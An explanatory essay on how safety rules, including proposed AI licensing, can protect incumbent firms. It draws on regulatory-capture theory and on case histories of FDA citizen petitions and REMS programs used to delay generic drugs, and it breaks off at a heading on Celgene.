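# How to Tell Safety Regulation from Incumbent Protection in AI Licensing

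## How a safety rule can also protect established firms

Governments use safety regulation to limit the harm that products and industries do. They may require a firm to get approval before it sells a medicine, to submit a product for testing, or to compensate the people it injures. The strictest form is licensing, which forbids an activity until a government body approves it. Legislators, researchers and technology companies have proposed all of these for artificial intelligence, and a few jurisdictions have passed AI safety laws. Critics say such laws mainly benefit the companies already in the lead. Economists call established firms incumbents and firms trying to enter a market entrants, and people were arguing over which safety rules protect the public and which protect incumbents long before AI.

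The public's case for regulation starts from harm to outsiders. A chemical plant and its customers can agree on a price that suits them both while people downwind breathe the fumes, and neither has much reason to care unless the law gives them one. Regulation can also help when buyers can't judge safety for themselves. Nobody can tell by looking at a tablet whether it is safe, so careless makers can undercut careful ones. American drug law developed around this second problem. A 1938 statute gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sole authority to approve prescription drugs. In 1962, after the agency had kept the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the US market, Congress also required proof that a drug works.

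A safety rule can protect established firms even if nobody intends it to, because the cost of complying rarely shrinks in proportion to the firm. Suppose a testing requirement costs $20 million a year. A company with $2 billion in sales would spend 1% of its revenue on testing, while a company with $40 million in sales would spend half. Waiting for a license also hurts small firms more, because a large firm can rely on income from its other products while a start-up with one product uses up its investors' money.

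### What incumbents can gain from a rule

Sometimes a rule is meant to protect established firms. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He was disputing the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. His argument is the root of the idea of regulatory capture, in which those who write or apply the rules come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense.

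Stigler argued that an industry with political power would prefer rules that keep out competitors to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's best example is the regulation of trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight. The limits had a legitimate purpose, since heavy trucks damage roads, but the railroads were also losing freight to trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck serving two or more railroad stations, and therefore competing with the railroad, could carry 7,000 pounds, while a truck serving only one station could carry 14,000. It is hard to see how protecting roads could justify the lower limit for trucks that competed with the railroad.

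Stigler tested how far such interests explained the weight limits elsewhere by comparing states on three measures: how many trucks farmers owned, how far the average rail shipment traveled, and how much of the highway system had a good surface. Rail distance mattered because trucks competed poorly on long hauls, so long-haul railroads had less to fear from them. For four-wheel trucks, higher values on all three measures went with looser limits, and together the measures accounted for about half the variation among states. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul went with roughly 2,900 more pounds of permitted weight. Because road quality also mattered, the laws seem to have reflected both the railroads' interests and real concern about the roads. For six-wheel trucks, the three measures explained only about a quarter of the variation, and the estimate for road quality was too imprecise to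 rely on.

Protecting an industry does not always mean protecting its largest firms. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest got 3.8%, which Stigler attributed to the political influence of small firms. Later readers have kept Stigler's insight but narrowed his claim. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still burden small firms more heavily, as the FDA's testing requirements do.

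In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when an incumbent profits from a rule it must also obey. They considered a dominant firm with many small competitors. If the firm sells below cost to drive them out, it loses money immediately, usually more than they do, in the hope of later profits. Raising its competitors' costs is profitable immediately, even if none of them leaves the market. Salop and Scheffman's example of a cheap way to do this is a mandatory product standard.

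The arithmetic is short. Say a rule adds an amount *m* to what it costs the small firms to make one more unit. They supply less, and the market price rises. If the dominant firm keeps its own output unchanged, the price rise is

Δp = m × s / (s + d)

where *s* is the extra output the small firms supply for each dollar on the price, and *d* is the amount that buyers cut back for each dollar. The dominant firm gains whenever Δp exceeds the increase in its own average cost. With s = 3 and d = 1, a rule that costs the small firms $8 a unit raises the price by $6. If the same rule costs the dominant firm $2 a unit, it earns $4 more on everything it sells. The gain vanishes when buyers can easily go elsewhere (a very large *d*) or when the rule burdens the dominant firm nearly as much as its rivals.

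Salop and Scheffman recognized that such a rule may benefit consumers despite the higher price if it makes them want the product more. That exception is important for safety rules, which often exist to let people buy with confidence.

An incumbent that wants a rule because it would hurt competitors still needs a public justification to get lawmakers to pass it. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how other supporters of the rule can supply one. Yandle, an economist who joined a White House price council in 1976, found that industry representatives sometimes feared he and his colleagues would succeed in getting rid of a costly rule. The title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws out of conviction, while bootleggers, who sell illegal liquor, support them because they shut down legal competition for a day. Regulators also like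 a simple ban because it is easy to enforce.

The bootleggers and the Baptists never have to meet, and the Baptists may be entirely right about drink. A bootlegger's support for a law is therefore little evidence of whether the law is good. It is a reason to examine the details closely, because several versions of a law can satisfy the Baptists, and the bootleggers will prefer one of them.

### A tilted market without a captured regulator

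Stigler advised scholars to infer a policy's true purpose from its effects, concluding that whoever gained was meant to gain. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that this inference fails, using a mathematical model of a product-approval agency based on the FDA.

The agency in the model wants to keep its reputation for protecting consumers. It treats approval as irreversible, because by the time a product has done enough harm to justify a recall, the agency's name has already suffered. It learns about a product's danger from trials, and the trials are noisy. The harm observed by time *t* is

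X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the true danger, z(t) is random noise and σ sets how loud the noise is. As results come in, the agency's estimate of μ becomes more precise. It approves when the estimate falls to a certain bar. Early in the review the bar is strict, since waiting still buys information, and it relaxes as the uncertainty shrinks. All firms have equal political influence, which is to say none that the agency responds to.

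Older and larger firms still get approved faster. An agency that has reviewed many products from one company knows how carefully that company works, so it begins the next review with less uncertainty and finishes sooner. Up to a point, even a familiar firm with a below-average safety history can get faster approval than an unknown firm with identical trial data.

The first drugs for a disease also get approved faster, because patients who have no treatment press the agency hard and patients who have one mostly stop. Suppose, leaving aside drugs still in development, that the first drug cures 60% of patients. A later drug with an 80% cure rate can help only 80% of the remaining 40%, or 32% of the original patients. The pressure to approve the better drug is about half what it was for the first, so the better drug waits longer. Large firms tend to reach new markets first, and they can also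 bear the wait more easily.

Carpenter cites several studies that found drug regulation favoring larger firms. Lacy Glenn Thomas reported in 1990 that the 1962 drug amendments cut innovation more at small firms than at large ones, and Mary Olson found in 1997 that firms with more employees and more FDA applications got quicker approvals. Both results are consistent with regulatory capture, but also with Carpenter's explanation. Controlling for a firm's past applications can help tell the two apart, because the advantage of size should fade if it comes from the FDA's familiarity with the firm but remain if it comes from the firm's influence. Carpenter's explanation also predicts that early approvals should depend on how well patients, rather than producers, have organized.

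The model is limited because it takes the flow of applications as given, whereas actual firms decide what to submit partly by guessing what the agency will accept. It also does not show that the FDA, or any other regulator, is free of capture. Carpenter says that influence and familiarity can operate together and make each other worse. But the model seriously weakens Stigler's method, because one would expect a market to tilt toward incumbents under an honest, careful regulator as well as under a captured one.

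Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set three requirements for proving capture. The accuser must define the public interest in a form that others could refute, and show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest. The accuser must also have evidence, beyond a motive, that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

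Few famous cases of alleged regulatory capture meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped pressing to change a federal limit on cotton dust once they had complied with it, and presumed that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but Carpenter and Moss point out that rules also persist because changing American law is slow and because the public likes them. Even the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the closest to proven, lacks firm evidence of the industry's intent and action. They admit that their standard will miss some real capture, but accept this because they think false accusations are the more common mistake.

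They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under "weak" capture, an industry has shaped a rule in its favor, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it, so the sensible response is to fix it. Under "strong" capture, scrapping or replacing the rule would serve the public better. A useful test therefore has to examine the harm, the cost and the alternatives as well as the motives, because a rule can shut out entrants without any capture and a captured rule can still be worth having.

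### How the rules reach medicines and AI models

Medicines supply the longest record of such disputes, most of which concern how generic drugs reach the American market. The first approved version of a medicine, the brand drug, goes through full clinical trials. Until 1984, a company that wanted to copy it faced much of the same expense. The Hatch-Waxman Act of that year created an abbreviated application. Feldman, Gray and Ashkenazi explain in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Companies Using Citizen Petitions to Hold Off Competition* that this lets the generic maker rely on the brand's trial data and prove only that its copy is bioequivalent, meaning that it works the same way in the body. The Act also allowed patent disputes to start earlier, so that a generic could be ready when the patents expired. A generic maker that wants to sell before then must challenge the patents, and if the brand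 company promptly sues, the FDA generally has to hold back final approval for up to 30 months. The first challenger can earn 180 days in which the FDA approves no later generic of the same kind. Generics rose from 13% of American prescriptions in 1980 to about 86% in 2013. The drawback of the system is that a competitor's entry now depends on an agency decision that the brand company has a strong reason to delay.

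Proposals for AI fall into three broad kinds, which apply at different times. Licensing comes before release, or even before training. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) models its proposal on the FDA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and would require developers to make a "safety case", a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough, before development begins. In evaluation, a body outside the developer tests the model or audits the company's safety practices. The findings may simply inform the public, or a law may attach consequences to them. Liability applies after the fact, when a court makes a developer pay for harm, though the prospect of paying should encourage care earlier. Insurers can add to that pressure by setting conditions for coverage, a possibility that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines for frontier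 developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each kind can favor established firms in a different way. Licensing delays new entrants, an evaluator may see their secrets, and a judgment that a large company could pay out of a week's revenue may bankrupt a start-up.

### Whether AI is especially prone to capture

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, sums up the reasons as rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources. These conditions make each other worse. When the technology changes every few months, an agency has to keep asking the people who build it, and those people work for a few very rich companies. Capture can happen without bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that it often works through expertise,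 through staff who move between agency and industry, and through the power to decide what gets discussed. Dickinson proposes passing fewer new statutes and letting old, general law, such as the law on injuries and fraud, deal with AI as it dealt with earlier inventions.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, applies Yandle's terms to the AI debate. It casts safety advocates as the Baptists, most of them sincere, and the leading AI companies as the potential bootleggers. The institute says the companies' motive is competition, since quality-adjusted prices for generative models have fallen about 80% since 2023 and the technical lead has passed among five or six companies. Firms under that pressure might well like a rule that slows the competitors behind them. By the standard of Carpenter and Moss, this argument from motive makes capture plausible but does not show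 that any company has brought it about.

Defenders of regulation respond partly by limiting which companies it covers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would base obligations on the amount of computing used in training, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A computing threshold would spare start-ups that build products on other companies' models, but it would do less for a company trying to join the leaders, which would cross the threshold at about the time it became a serious rival. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, takes the cost objection seriously and argues instead that governments should write lighter rules and give the regulator power to revise them.

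Other scholars see weak regulation as the greater danger. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, whose main worry was that industry influence would leave the United States with weak AI rules or none. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues counted 249 instances of what they classify as capture, in 27 patterns, across 100 news articles from 2023 to 2025. The count reflects what reporters noticed and does not show that each case meets the three-part standard, but it suggests that AI lobbying aims at much more than keeping entrants out.

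Carpenter and Moss call influence that weakens rules "corrosive" capture, and they believe it has drawn more alarm in recent decades than the entry barriers that worried Stigler. Their examples include federal banking agencies that, in the 1990s and early 2000s, ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the national banks they supervised. An AI company could want a demanding license for the firms behind it, a mild regulator for itself, or both.

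The regulator may also have purposes of its own. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) accepts that heavy compliance costs can leave only the large labs able to comply. It warns that an agency strong enough to hold back a frontier model could use its safety powers to spy on the labs' capabilities, demand hidden access to their systems, or punish a company that has fallen out of political favor. Most proposals don't address this danger.

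## Citizen petitions against generic drugs

Since the 1970s, anyone has been able to send the FDA a citizen petition, a formal request that it take or refrain from an action, and the agency has to answer. The reformers who created this process hoped that public participation would stop industries from capturing the agencies that regulated them (Feldman, Frondorf et al., 2017, *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games*). But drug companies also used petitions to demand more tests of generics that were about to compete with their brand-name drugs. These petitions could protect patients when the concern was sound, but they could also delay competition when it wasn't.

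### Why a failed petition can pay

Suppose a generic maker has applied for approval with data showing that its copy is bioequivalent. The brand company petitions the FDA, arguing that the agency's test is too weak for this drug and that every copy should go through clinical trials. Scientists from several parts of the agency have to study the argument, and its lawyers have to prepare an answer that could end up in court. The FDA hesitates to approve the generic before they finish, because if the petitioner is right, patients would be taking a faulty product. It therefore usually answered the petition before approving the generic or on the same day, so a generic that had passed every other part of its review would wait. The brand company could also keep adding supplements to the petition, and the FDA had to consider those too.

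Take an invented drug with sales of $300 million a year, or $25 million a month, that will lose 70% of those sales once generics arrive. Each month of delay keeps $17.5 million in sales for the brand company. If half of that is profit, the month is worth $8.75 million. A petition that costs $1 million to prepare is then worth filing whenever

p × $8.75 million > $1 million

where *p* is the chance that the petition delays the generic by a month. Anything above about 11% will do. The chance that the FDA agrees with the petition doesn't appear in the formula at all.

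Buyers lose less than the brand company gains in sales, because they would have paid something for the generic. With a single generic selling at a 25% discount, they would have saved a little over $4 million of the $17.5 million. At a 75% discount, which the Congressional Budget Office reported as the average in 2010, they would have saved about $13 million.

### Vancocin

The best-documented case concerns Vancocin capsules, an antibiotic for a dangerous bowel infection. Most of the detail comes from the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal antitrust agency, filed in 2017. The FTC had obtained the drug company's internal documents, but no court ever tried its allegations.

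Vancocin works inside the gut and barely enters the bloodstream. Eli Lilly won approval for the capsules in 1986 by relying on laboratory tests of how quickly they dissolved, since the FDA already knew the same medicine worked as a liquid. ViroPharma, a small company with no other products on the market, bought the capsules in 2004. By 2011 it had raised the wholesale price of the smaller capsule from $6.38 to $24.61, and annual sales had grown from about $40 million in 2003 to almost $300 million.

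The capsules had no patent protection, so the main obstacle for generic makers was an FDA recommendation that they run clinical trials on sick patients. In February 2006 the agency told one of them, Akorn, that laboratory dissolution tests could be enough. ViroPharma filed its petition in March. A consultant who had once directed the FDA's bioequivalence division had already warned the company that it would not persuade the agency without clinical data. In June another consultant gave it a plan that listed petitions and lawsuits among the "tactics" for slowing generics.

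Over the next six years ViroPharma made 43 submissions to the FDA. These were 24 petition filings, 18 public comments, and a supplemental application in which it claimed three more years of exclusive sales. The company also sued the agency three times and won none of the cases. According to the FTC, none of the submissions included clinical data to support the company's position.

ViroPharma's main scientific argument had some basis. A diseased gut differs from a healthy one, so a capsule that dissolves properly in the laboratory might behave differently in a patient. The FDA replied that this was equally true of Vancocin, and that a generic with the same ingredients in the same amounts that dissolved in the same way would behave like Vancocin inside any given patient. In August 2009 the agency put its approach to a panel of sixteen outside experts, who supported it unanimously. One of ViroPharma's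 consultants later privately called the FDA's point "annoyingly true".

ViroPharma made 23 more submissions after that vote. In some of them it asked the FDA a total of more than 170 factual questions, which the agency later called an improper use of the petition process. In April 2010, after hearing that Akorn expected to start selling within days, ViroPharma filed its claim to three years of exclusivity. Its chief scientific officer described the claim as a "Hail Mary pass". That July, an FDA employee told Akorn that its application was ready for approval but that the agency had to resolve the petition filings first.

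On April 9, 2012, the FDA rejected ViroPharma's scientific arguments and approved three generics, including Akorn's. Karst (2012), whose law firm represented Akorn, thought in *FDA Denies ViroPharma Citizen Petition and Approves Generic VANCOCIN* that the agency's response might be the longest it had ever given to a petition. Within three months of the approvals, unit sales of the brand had fallen by 65% for one strength and 69% for the other.

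Akorn had waited 21 months since July 2010. At the rate in the invented example, a delay that long is worth about $370 million in sales, and the FTC put the cost to buyers at hundreds of millions of dollars. The FDA is partly to blame, because it took 32 months to answer after the panel's vote. According to the FTC, it took that long because ViroPharma made a new filing each time the FDA came close to finishing. The FDA did publish its recommended test and invite comments on it, as ViroPharma had asked. That made the process more open, but it could hardly justify the filings ViroPharma made after the panel had voted.

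### The FTC's suit and the right to petition

By the time the FTC sued in February 2017, Shire had bought ViroPharma and sold Vancocin. Shire (2017) called the case wholly without merit and pointed out that it had played no role in the petitions. A federal judge in Delaware dismissed the suit in March 2018 but allowed the FTC to amend its complaint. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in February 2019.

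Neither court decided whether the petitions were illegal. The FTC had sued under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it sue directly in federal court when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. ViroPharma had stopped petitioning almost five years before the suit. The FTC argued that a past violation and a reasonable likelihood of another were enough, but the judges held that the statute's wording ruled this out.

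The FTC can still bring such a case through its own slower administrative process, or go to court while a petition is pending. Tyler, in *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma*, sees a practical problem with the second route because the FTC might have to prove that a petition was a sham before the FDA had ruled on it. The Third Circuit also warned that suing over long-past petitions could discourage lawful petitioning, in a closing passage quoted in CA3blog's *New opinion* post.

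The warning refers to a constitutional limit on antitrust law. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and the Supreme Court has interpreted the antitrust statutes so that they do not punish people for using that right. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers, much as in Stigler's account of the truck weight limits. The Court held that the campaign did not violate antitrust law, even though the railroads meant to damage their competitors. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended the protection to efforts to influence executive officials. This protection, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, allows a company to openly ask for a rule that would ruin its rivals.

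The protection doesn't cover shams, in which a company uses a government process itself, rather than its outcome, to hurt a competitor. The Supreme Court set out a two-part test in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). A court first asks whether the filing was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable person could realistically have expected it to succeed. The court considers motive only if the filing was baseless, and then asks whether the filer wanted to use the process to interfere with a competitor's business. A company that files purely to buy time is therefore protected if a reasonable petitioner might have hoped to win, even if a memo about "tactics" reveals its motive.

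Repeated filings can fall under a different standard. *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972) concerned trucking companies that had repeatedly opposed their rivals' applications for operating rights. As the Washington Legal Foundation (2017) summarizes the case, the challenger has to show that a company abused the process by filing a series of petitions without probable cause and regardless of the merits. Courts then consider the pattern as a whole, and abuse is easier to prove against a company that files dozens of times and keeps losing.

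This explains why Shire argued in the Vancocin case that its many filings were all parts of a single petition. If a court accepted that, the 1993 test would apply, and Shire would have needed to show only that a reasonable company could have expected the argument about diseased guts to succeed. The district judge rejected Shire's Noerr-Pennington defense at an early stage of the case. But as Dechert's *The Third Circuit Clips the Federal Trade Commission's Wings* (2019) notes, neither court based its decision on the substance of the allegations, so the case settled little about when drug petitions are shams.

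### What Congress changed in 2007

While the Vancocin petition was pending, Congress passed section 505(q), which limits how much a petition can delay a competing drug. The section covers only petitions filed on or after September 27, 2007. ViroPharma filed its petition in 2006, so the limits never applied to it or its later supplements.

Under section 505(q), the FDA may not delay approving a generic because of a petition unless it determines that the delay is necessary to protect public health. It must answer the petition within 150 days (180 before 2012), and this deadline cannot be extended, even with the petitioner's consent. Petitioners must certify under penalty of perjury when they learned of the information they rely on and who is paying them, and must include any unfavorable information they know of. The FDA may deny a petition without a full review if the petitioner filed it mainly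 for delay and it does not on its face raise a valid scientific or regulatory issue. The agency must also report to Congress each year how many approvals were delayed by petitions and for how long.

The public health exception is wider than it sounds. According to FDA's *Citizen Petitions and Petitions for Stay of Action Subject to Section 505(q)* (2019), the agency first asks whether the generic would be ready for approval if not for the issues in the petition. If so, it supposes that it approves the generic now and the petitioner later turns out to be right, and asks whether having the drug on the market in the meantime could harm the public. A doubt about bioequivalence can meet that test, and petitions against generics often raise such doubts, so much of the protection for generic makers comes from the 150-day deadline. A delay of that length would still be worth about $86 million in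 sales to the maker of the hypothetical drug.

### How often petitions succeed

In *Citizen Petitions* (2016), Carrier and Minniti examined every 505(q) petition filed from 2011 to 2015. Brand companies filed 92% of them, and the FDA rejected 92%. Petitioners filed 39% within six months of the expiration of a patent or exclusivity period, and only 2% of those succeeded. The FDA granted none of the petitions it decided on the same day it approved the generic. Carrier and a different co-author had earlier found that the FDA denied 81% of petitions from 2001 to 2010, and that petitions by brand companies against generics rose from 9 a year to 16 after the 2007 law.

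Feldman and colleagues collected all the citizen petitions the FDA received from 2000 to 2012, on all subjects, and identified those that could have delayed a generic drug. These made up nearly 15% of the total and as much as 20% in some years. The researchers then matched each one to the generic application it was most likely to affect. The largest group was filed within six months of the generic's approval, which they interpreted as a last effort to hold off competition.

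That reading is plausible, but the measure is flawed. From late 2007 the FDA had to answer these petitions within about six months, so if it approved a generic on the day it answered, the petition would fall in the "within six months" group whatever the company's reason for filing. Carrier and Minniti's measure avoids this problem because a petition can't change a patent's expiration date.

A late petition can also be innocent, because the FDA generally doesn't disclose that it is reviewing a generic and a brand company may learn of the application late. Some late petitions are harder to excuse. Carrier's *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* describes one that Mylan filed in January 2015 against Teva's version of the EpiPen, an emergency treatment for allergic reactions. Teva had handed over detailed product descriptions in litigation in September 2010, more than four years earlier.

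The official record looks less one-sided than the academic studies. The FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* gives the outcomes of all 265 petitions that the agency resolved under section 505(q) between fiscal years 2008 and 2023. The table below shows totals for the full period and for two shorter periods within it.

| Fiscal years | Denied | Granted | Granted in part | Withdrawn | Total |
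|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2023 | 189 | 10 | 58 | 8 | 265 |
| 2011–2015 | 72 | 3 | 26 | 4 | 105 |
| 2019–2023 | 29 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 34 |

Over the whole period, the FDA denied 71% of petitions outright. For 2011 to 2015, the years that Carrier and Minniti studied, the figure is 69%, while they found 92%. The gap is most likely due to how split decisions were counted. If all 26 petitions that the FDA granted in part count as denials, the rate rises to 93%. The two sets also differ slightly because Carrier and Minniti counted petitions by filing date and the FDA by the date of its answer.

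Neither way of counting is clearly fairer. A partial grant can mean that the petitioner spotted a real problem, or that the FDA agreed to something minor while rejecting the main request, as it did with ViroPharma. A denial doesn't always mean that the petitioner was wrong, either. The FDA often denies a petition without commenting on its substance when it is still reviewing the generic, because a ruling could deprive the generic maker of its right to contest a refusal to approve its drug. On the official count, about a quarter of petitions were granted at least in part, and the FDA (2019) said, while announcing measures against abuse, that petitions can raise relevant concerns. A ban on petitions from competitors would also have blocked the ones that raised such concerns.

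The success rate also doesn't show how much delay petitions cause. The FDA counted only ten delayed approvals between 2008 and 2015. Carrier objects that the FDA treats a petition as causing no delay if the agency answers it by the deadline, even though the generic might have been approved sooner without the petition. When the FDA denies a petition and approves the generic on the same day, the generic might have been waiting for the petition to be decided. Or the FDA might have already decided to deny the petition and waited to announce it until the generic was ready, perhaps to make a lawsuit less likely, in which case the petition caused no delay. Carrier wants the FDA to disclose when it would have approved each generic without the petition, which would show which explanation is right.

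### The 2019 guidance and the fall in petitions

For years the FDA complained that section 505(q) was not discouraging petitions meant for delay. *The FTC Takes Action for Alleged Anticompetitive Citizen Petitioning Activities* (Karst 2017) collects several of its rebukes. In 2013 the agency referred to the FTC a petition about generic versions of the addiction drug Suboxone. On December 26, 2016, it received a petition about generic versions of the multiple sclerosis drug Ampyra, seventeen business days before the drug's exclusivity ended. The FDA denied that petition in January as filed inappropriately close to the end of exclusivity.

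The FDA's power to quickly deny petitions meant to delay generic drugs had proved nearly useless. The agency described the standard as extremely difficult to meet, because the author's purpose is rarely clear from the petition and an expert can make almost any doubt sound valid at first reading. Officials may also be held responsible if they dismiss a warning too quickly and patients are harmed. Carrier proposed replacing the standard with a rule that companies must petition within a year of learning of a problem, with waivers for unusual cases. A filing date is much easier to check than a motive, but the waivers would have to be generous because a late warning can still be true.

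In September 2019 the FDA instead published the factors it would weigh in judging whether a company had filed mainly for delay. They include

- waiting an unreasonable time after learning the relevant facts;
- filing a series of petitions on issues the company could have raised in the first;
- filing close to the first date on which the FDA could approve a competitor;
- offering little or no data, or repeating a point the FDA has already answered;
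- ignoring an earlier invitation to comment on the same standard;
- asking that competitors meet stricter requirements than the petitioner's own product had to meet.

The company's record of past petitions also counts, and no single factor is decisive. The Vancocin filings fit most of this list. ViroPharma knew from 2004 about an unusual inactive ingredient in its capsules but did not raise it until 2009, and it demanded clinical trials that its own capsules had never gone through. However, it did submit seventeen comments when the FDA invited them.

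If the FDA concludes that a company filed a petition mainly to cause delay, it intends to refer the matter to the FTC and tell Congress. According to its *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*, the agency did this with a petition it received in November 2021 and answered 37 days later. It found that the petition raised no valid issue and appeared to be meant mainly to cause delay.

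Petitions have become rare since the guidance. The FDA resolved 28 in fiscal 2017 and 21 in fiscal 2018, but it received seven in fiscal 2022 and four in fiscal 2023. It reported no delayed approvals in either of those last two years. The FDA says the guidance may have contributed to the decline, but that it is unclear whether the trend will last.

The guidance also changed which petitions count. The FDA now applies section 505(q) only if the target date for finishing its review of a competing drug falls within 150 days of the petition. Petitions filed earlier in the review, which the agency would once have counted, no longer appear in these figures, so some of the decline may come from the new definition. But an early petition is less likely to delay a generic, because the FDA can consider it while the rest of the review continues.

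The FDA also objects to the deadline itself. Section 505(q) requires it to put petitions about competing drugs ahead of other work, including petitions that raise safety concerns about medicines already in use. The agency has generally met the deadline, but partly by taking staff away from that other work. A law meant to stop companies from abusing a safety process therefore gave their petitions priority over other people's warnings. At four petitions a year, the amount of staff time diverted is probably small, but it would grow again if companies returned to filing twenty or more.

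Some members of Congress have tried to strengthen the penalties instead. The Stop STALLING Act, which Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley reintroduced in 2025, would let the FTC seek civil penalties in court from companies that file sham petitions against generics. The company in the invented example would then risk a penalty on top of the $1 million it spent preparing its hopeless petition.

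## Drug-safety programs used to keep generics out

A citizen petition can delay a generic that has nearly finished its review. Some brand companies stopped competitors much earlier, before they could test a copy, by citing the safety restrictions on their own drugs. The FDA calls a set of such restrictions a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS. In 2007 Congress gave the agency the power to require one for drugs too dangerous to sell with only a printed warning.

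### Why some drugs need a REMS

Thalidomide is the clearest reason some drugs need safety programs. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, a German company sold it in Europe for morning sickness, among other uses. By the FDA's estimate, more than 10,000 children in 46 countries were born with deformities because of it. The drug later turned out to help other patients, and in 1998 the FDA approved Thalomid, a version made by the American company Celgene, for a complication of leprosy. Doctors now also use it to treat multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

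*A Second Look at the CREATES Act*, a 2016 Federalist Society article that defends the brand companies, describes the restrictions on Thalomid. Only certified doctors can prescribe it, and only certified pharmacies dispense it. Doctors must counsel patients, provide contraception and give pregnancy tests. A pharmacy can't fill the prescription without a code, which a secure database issues once everyone has completed the steps.

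Milder measures have failed with other drugs. The FDA approved the acne medicine Accutane in 1982 with warnings against taking it during pregnancy. Reports of malformed babies arrived the next year, and letters repeating the warnings went to 500,000 prescribers and 60,000 pharmacists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)*. A program of consent forms and counseling kits followed in 1988. The FDA eventually had to restrict who could distribute the drug.

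*Generic Drug Development* (2019), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, counted 74 active REMS in March 2019, covering 523 drugs. Most of those drugs were covered because people misuse them, as they do opioids. Some programs require only a leaflet for patients or a plan for informing doctors. But 51 of the 74 restricted how people could prescribe, dispense or use the drug, and 35 of those limited sales to specially certified pharmacies, hospitals or clinics.

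### Two ways to block a competitor

A generic maker has to test its copy against the original to show that the two are bioequivalent, and it usually buys samples of the original from a wholesaler. If the drug's safety program (REMS) limits sales to certified pharmacies, the wholesaler may be breaking the rules if it sells to anyone else. The generic maker then has to ask the brand company, which can refuse or delay. Amneal, a generic maker, told a Senate hearing in June 2016 that it had asked for samples of one restricted drug in December 2013, had signed a supply agreement only four months before the hearing, and still had no samples.

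The second obstacle, later in the process, was negotiating a shared safety program. A generic of a restricted drug also needs safety measures, and the 2007 law generally required the brand and generic companies to run a single program so that doctors and pharmacists would have to register only once. Before the FDA could approve the generic, the companies therefore had to agree on how to divide the costs, who would be liable for injuries, and how to protect confidential information. A brand company might also hold patents on the program itself, as Celgene did for Thalomid.

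Such talks would be hard even between willing companies, and three of the four brand companies with experience of them told GAO that they were difficult and complex. But one generic maker said that brand companies wouldn't meet with it at all, and another said its talks had lasted almost two years. The FDA could waive the requirement for a joint program if the burden outweighed the benefits, or if the generic maker couldn't get a license to a patented part of the program. It regarded waivers as a last resort, and by early 2019 it had granted three of the 13 requested since 2007. In one case, the makers of generic versions of Lotronex, a bowel drug, set up their own program after talks with the brand company failed.

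In 2007, Congress banned brand companies from using these restrictions to block or delay a generic. But the ban carried no penalty, and neither the FDA nor a generic maker could enforce it. The Congressional Research Service's *The CREATES Act of 2019 and Lowering Drug Prices* (2019) recounts that an early version of the 2007 law would have required brand companies to supply samples, but Congress dropped that provision before passing the law.

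The FDA tried to help generic makers get samples by reviewing their study plans. If a plan's protections matched those in the REMS, the agency would send the brand company a letter saying that selling samples would not violate the program. It issued 12 such letters from 2016 to 2018, in response to 22 requests. Three of the four generic makers GAO interviewed called the letters useless because they didn't require anyone to sell. Two brand companies said they now asked generic makers to get a letter before they would consider selling, which added a step to the process the letters were meant to ease.

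The FDA also published a list of drugs that generic makers had complained they couldn't get. In February 2019 it contained 54 drugs, 29 of which had no REMS restrictions on distribution. For those 29, the brand companies were using private contracts with their distributors. The agency didn't check the complaints, but the list suggests that safety programs gave brand companies a convenient reason to refuse sales, though they could refuse without one. A 2014 study put the cost of both kinds of restriction at $5.4 billion a year, but the generic industry's trade association, which had an interest in the result, sponsored it. In 2018 the Congressional Research Service knew of no official estimate of what a law against the practice would save.

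### Celgene, Thalomid and Revlimid

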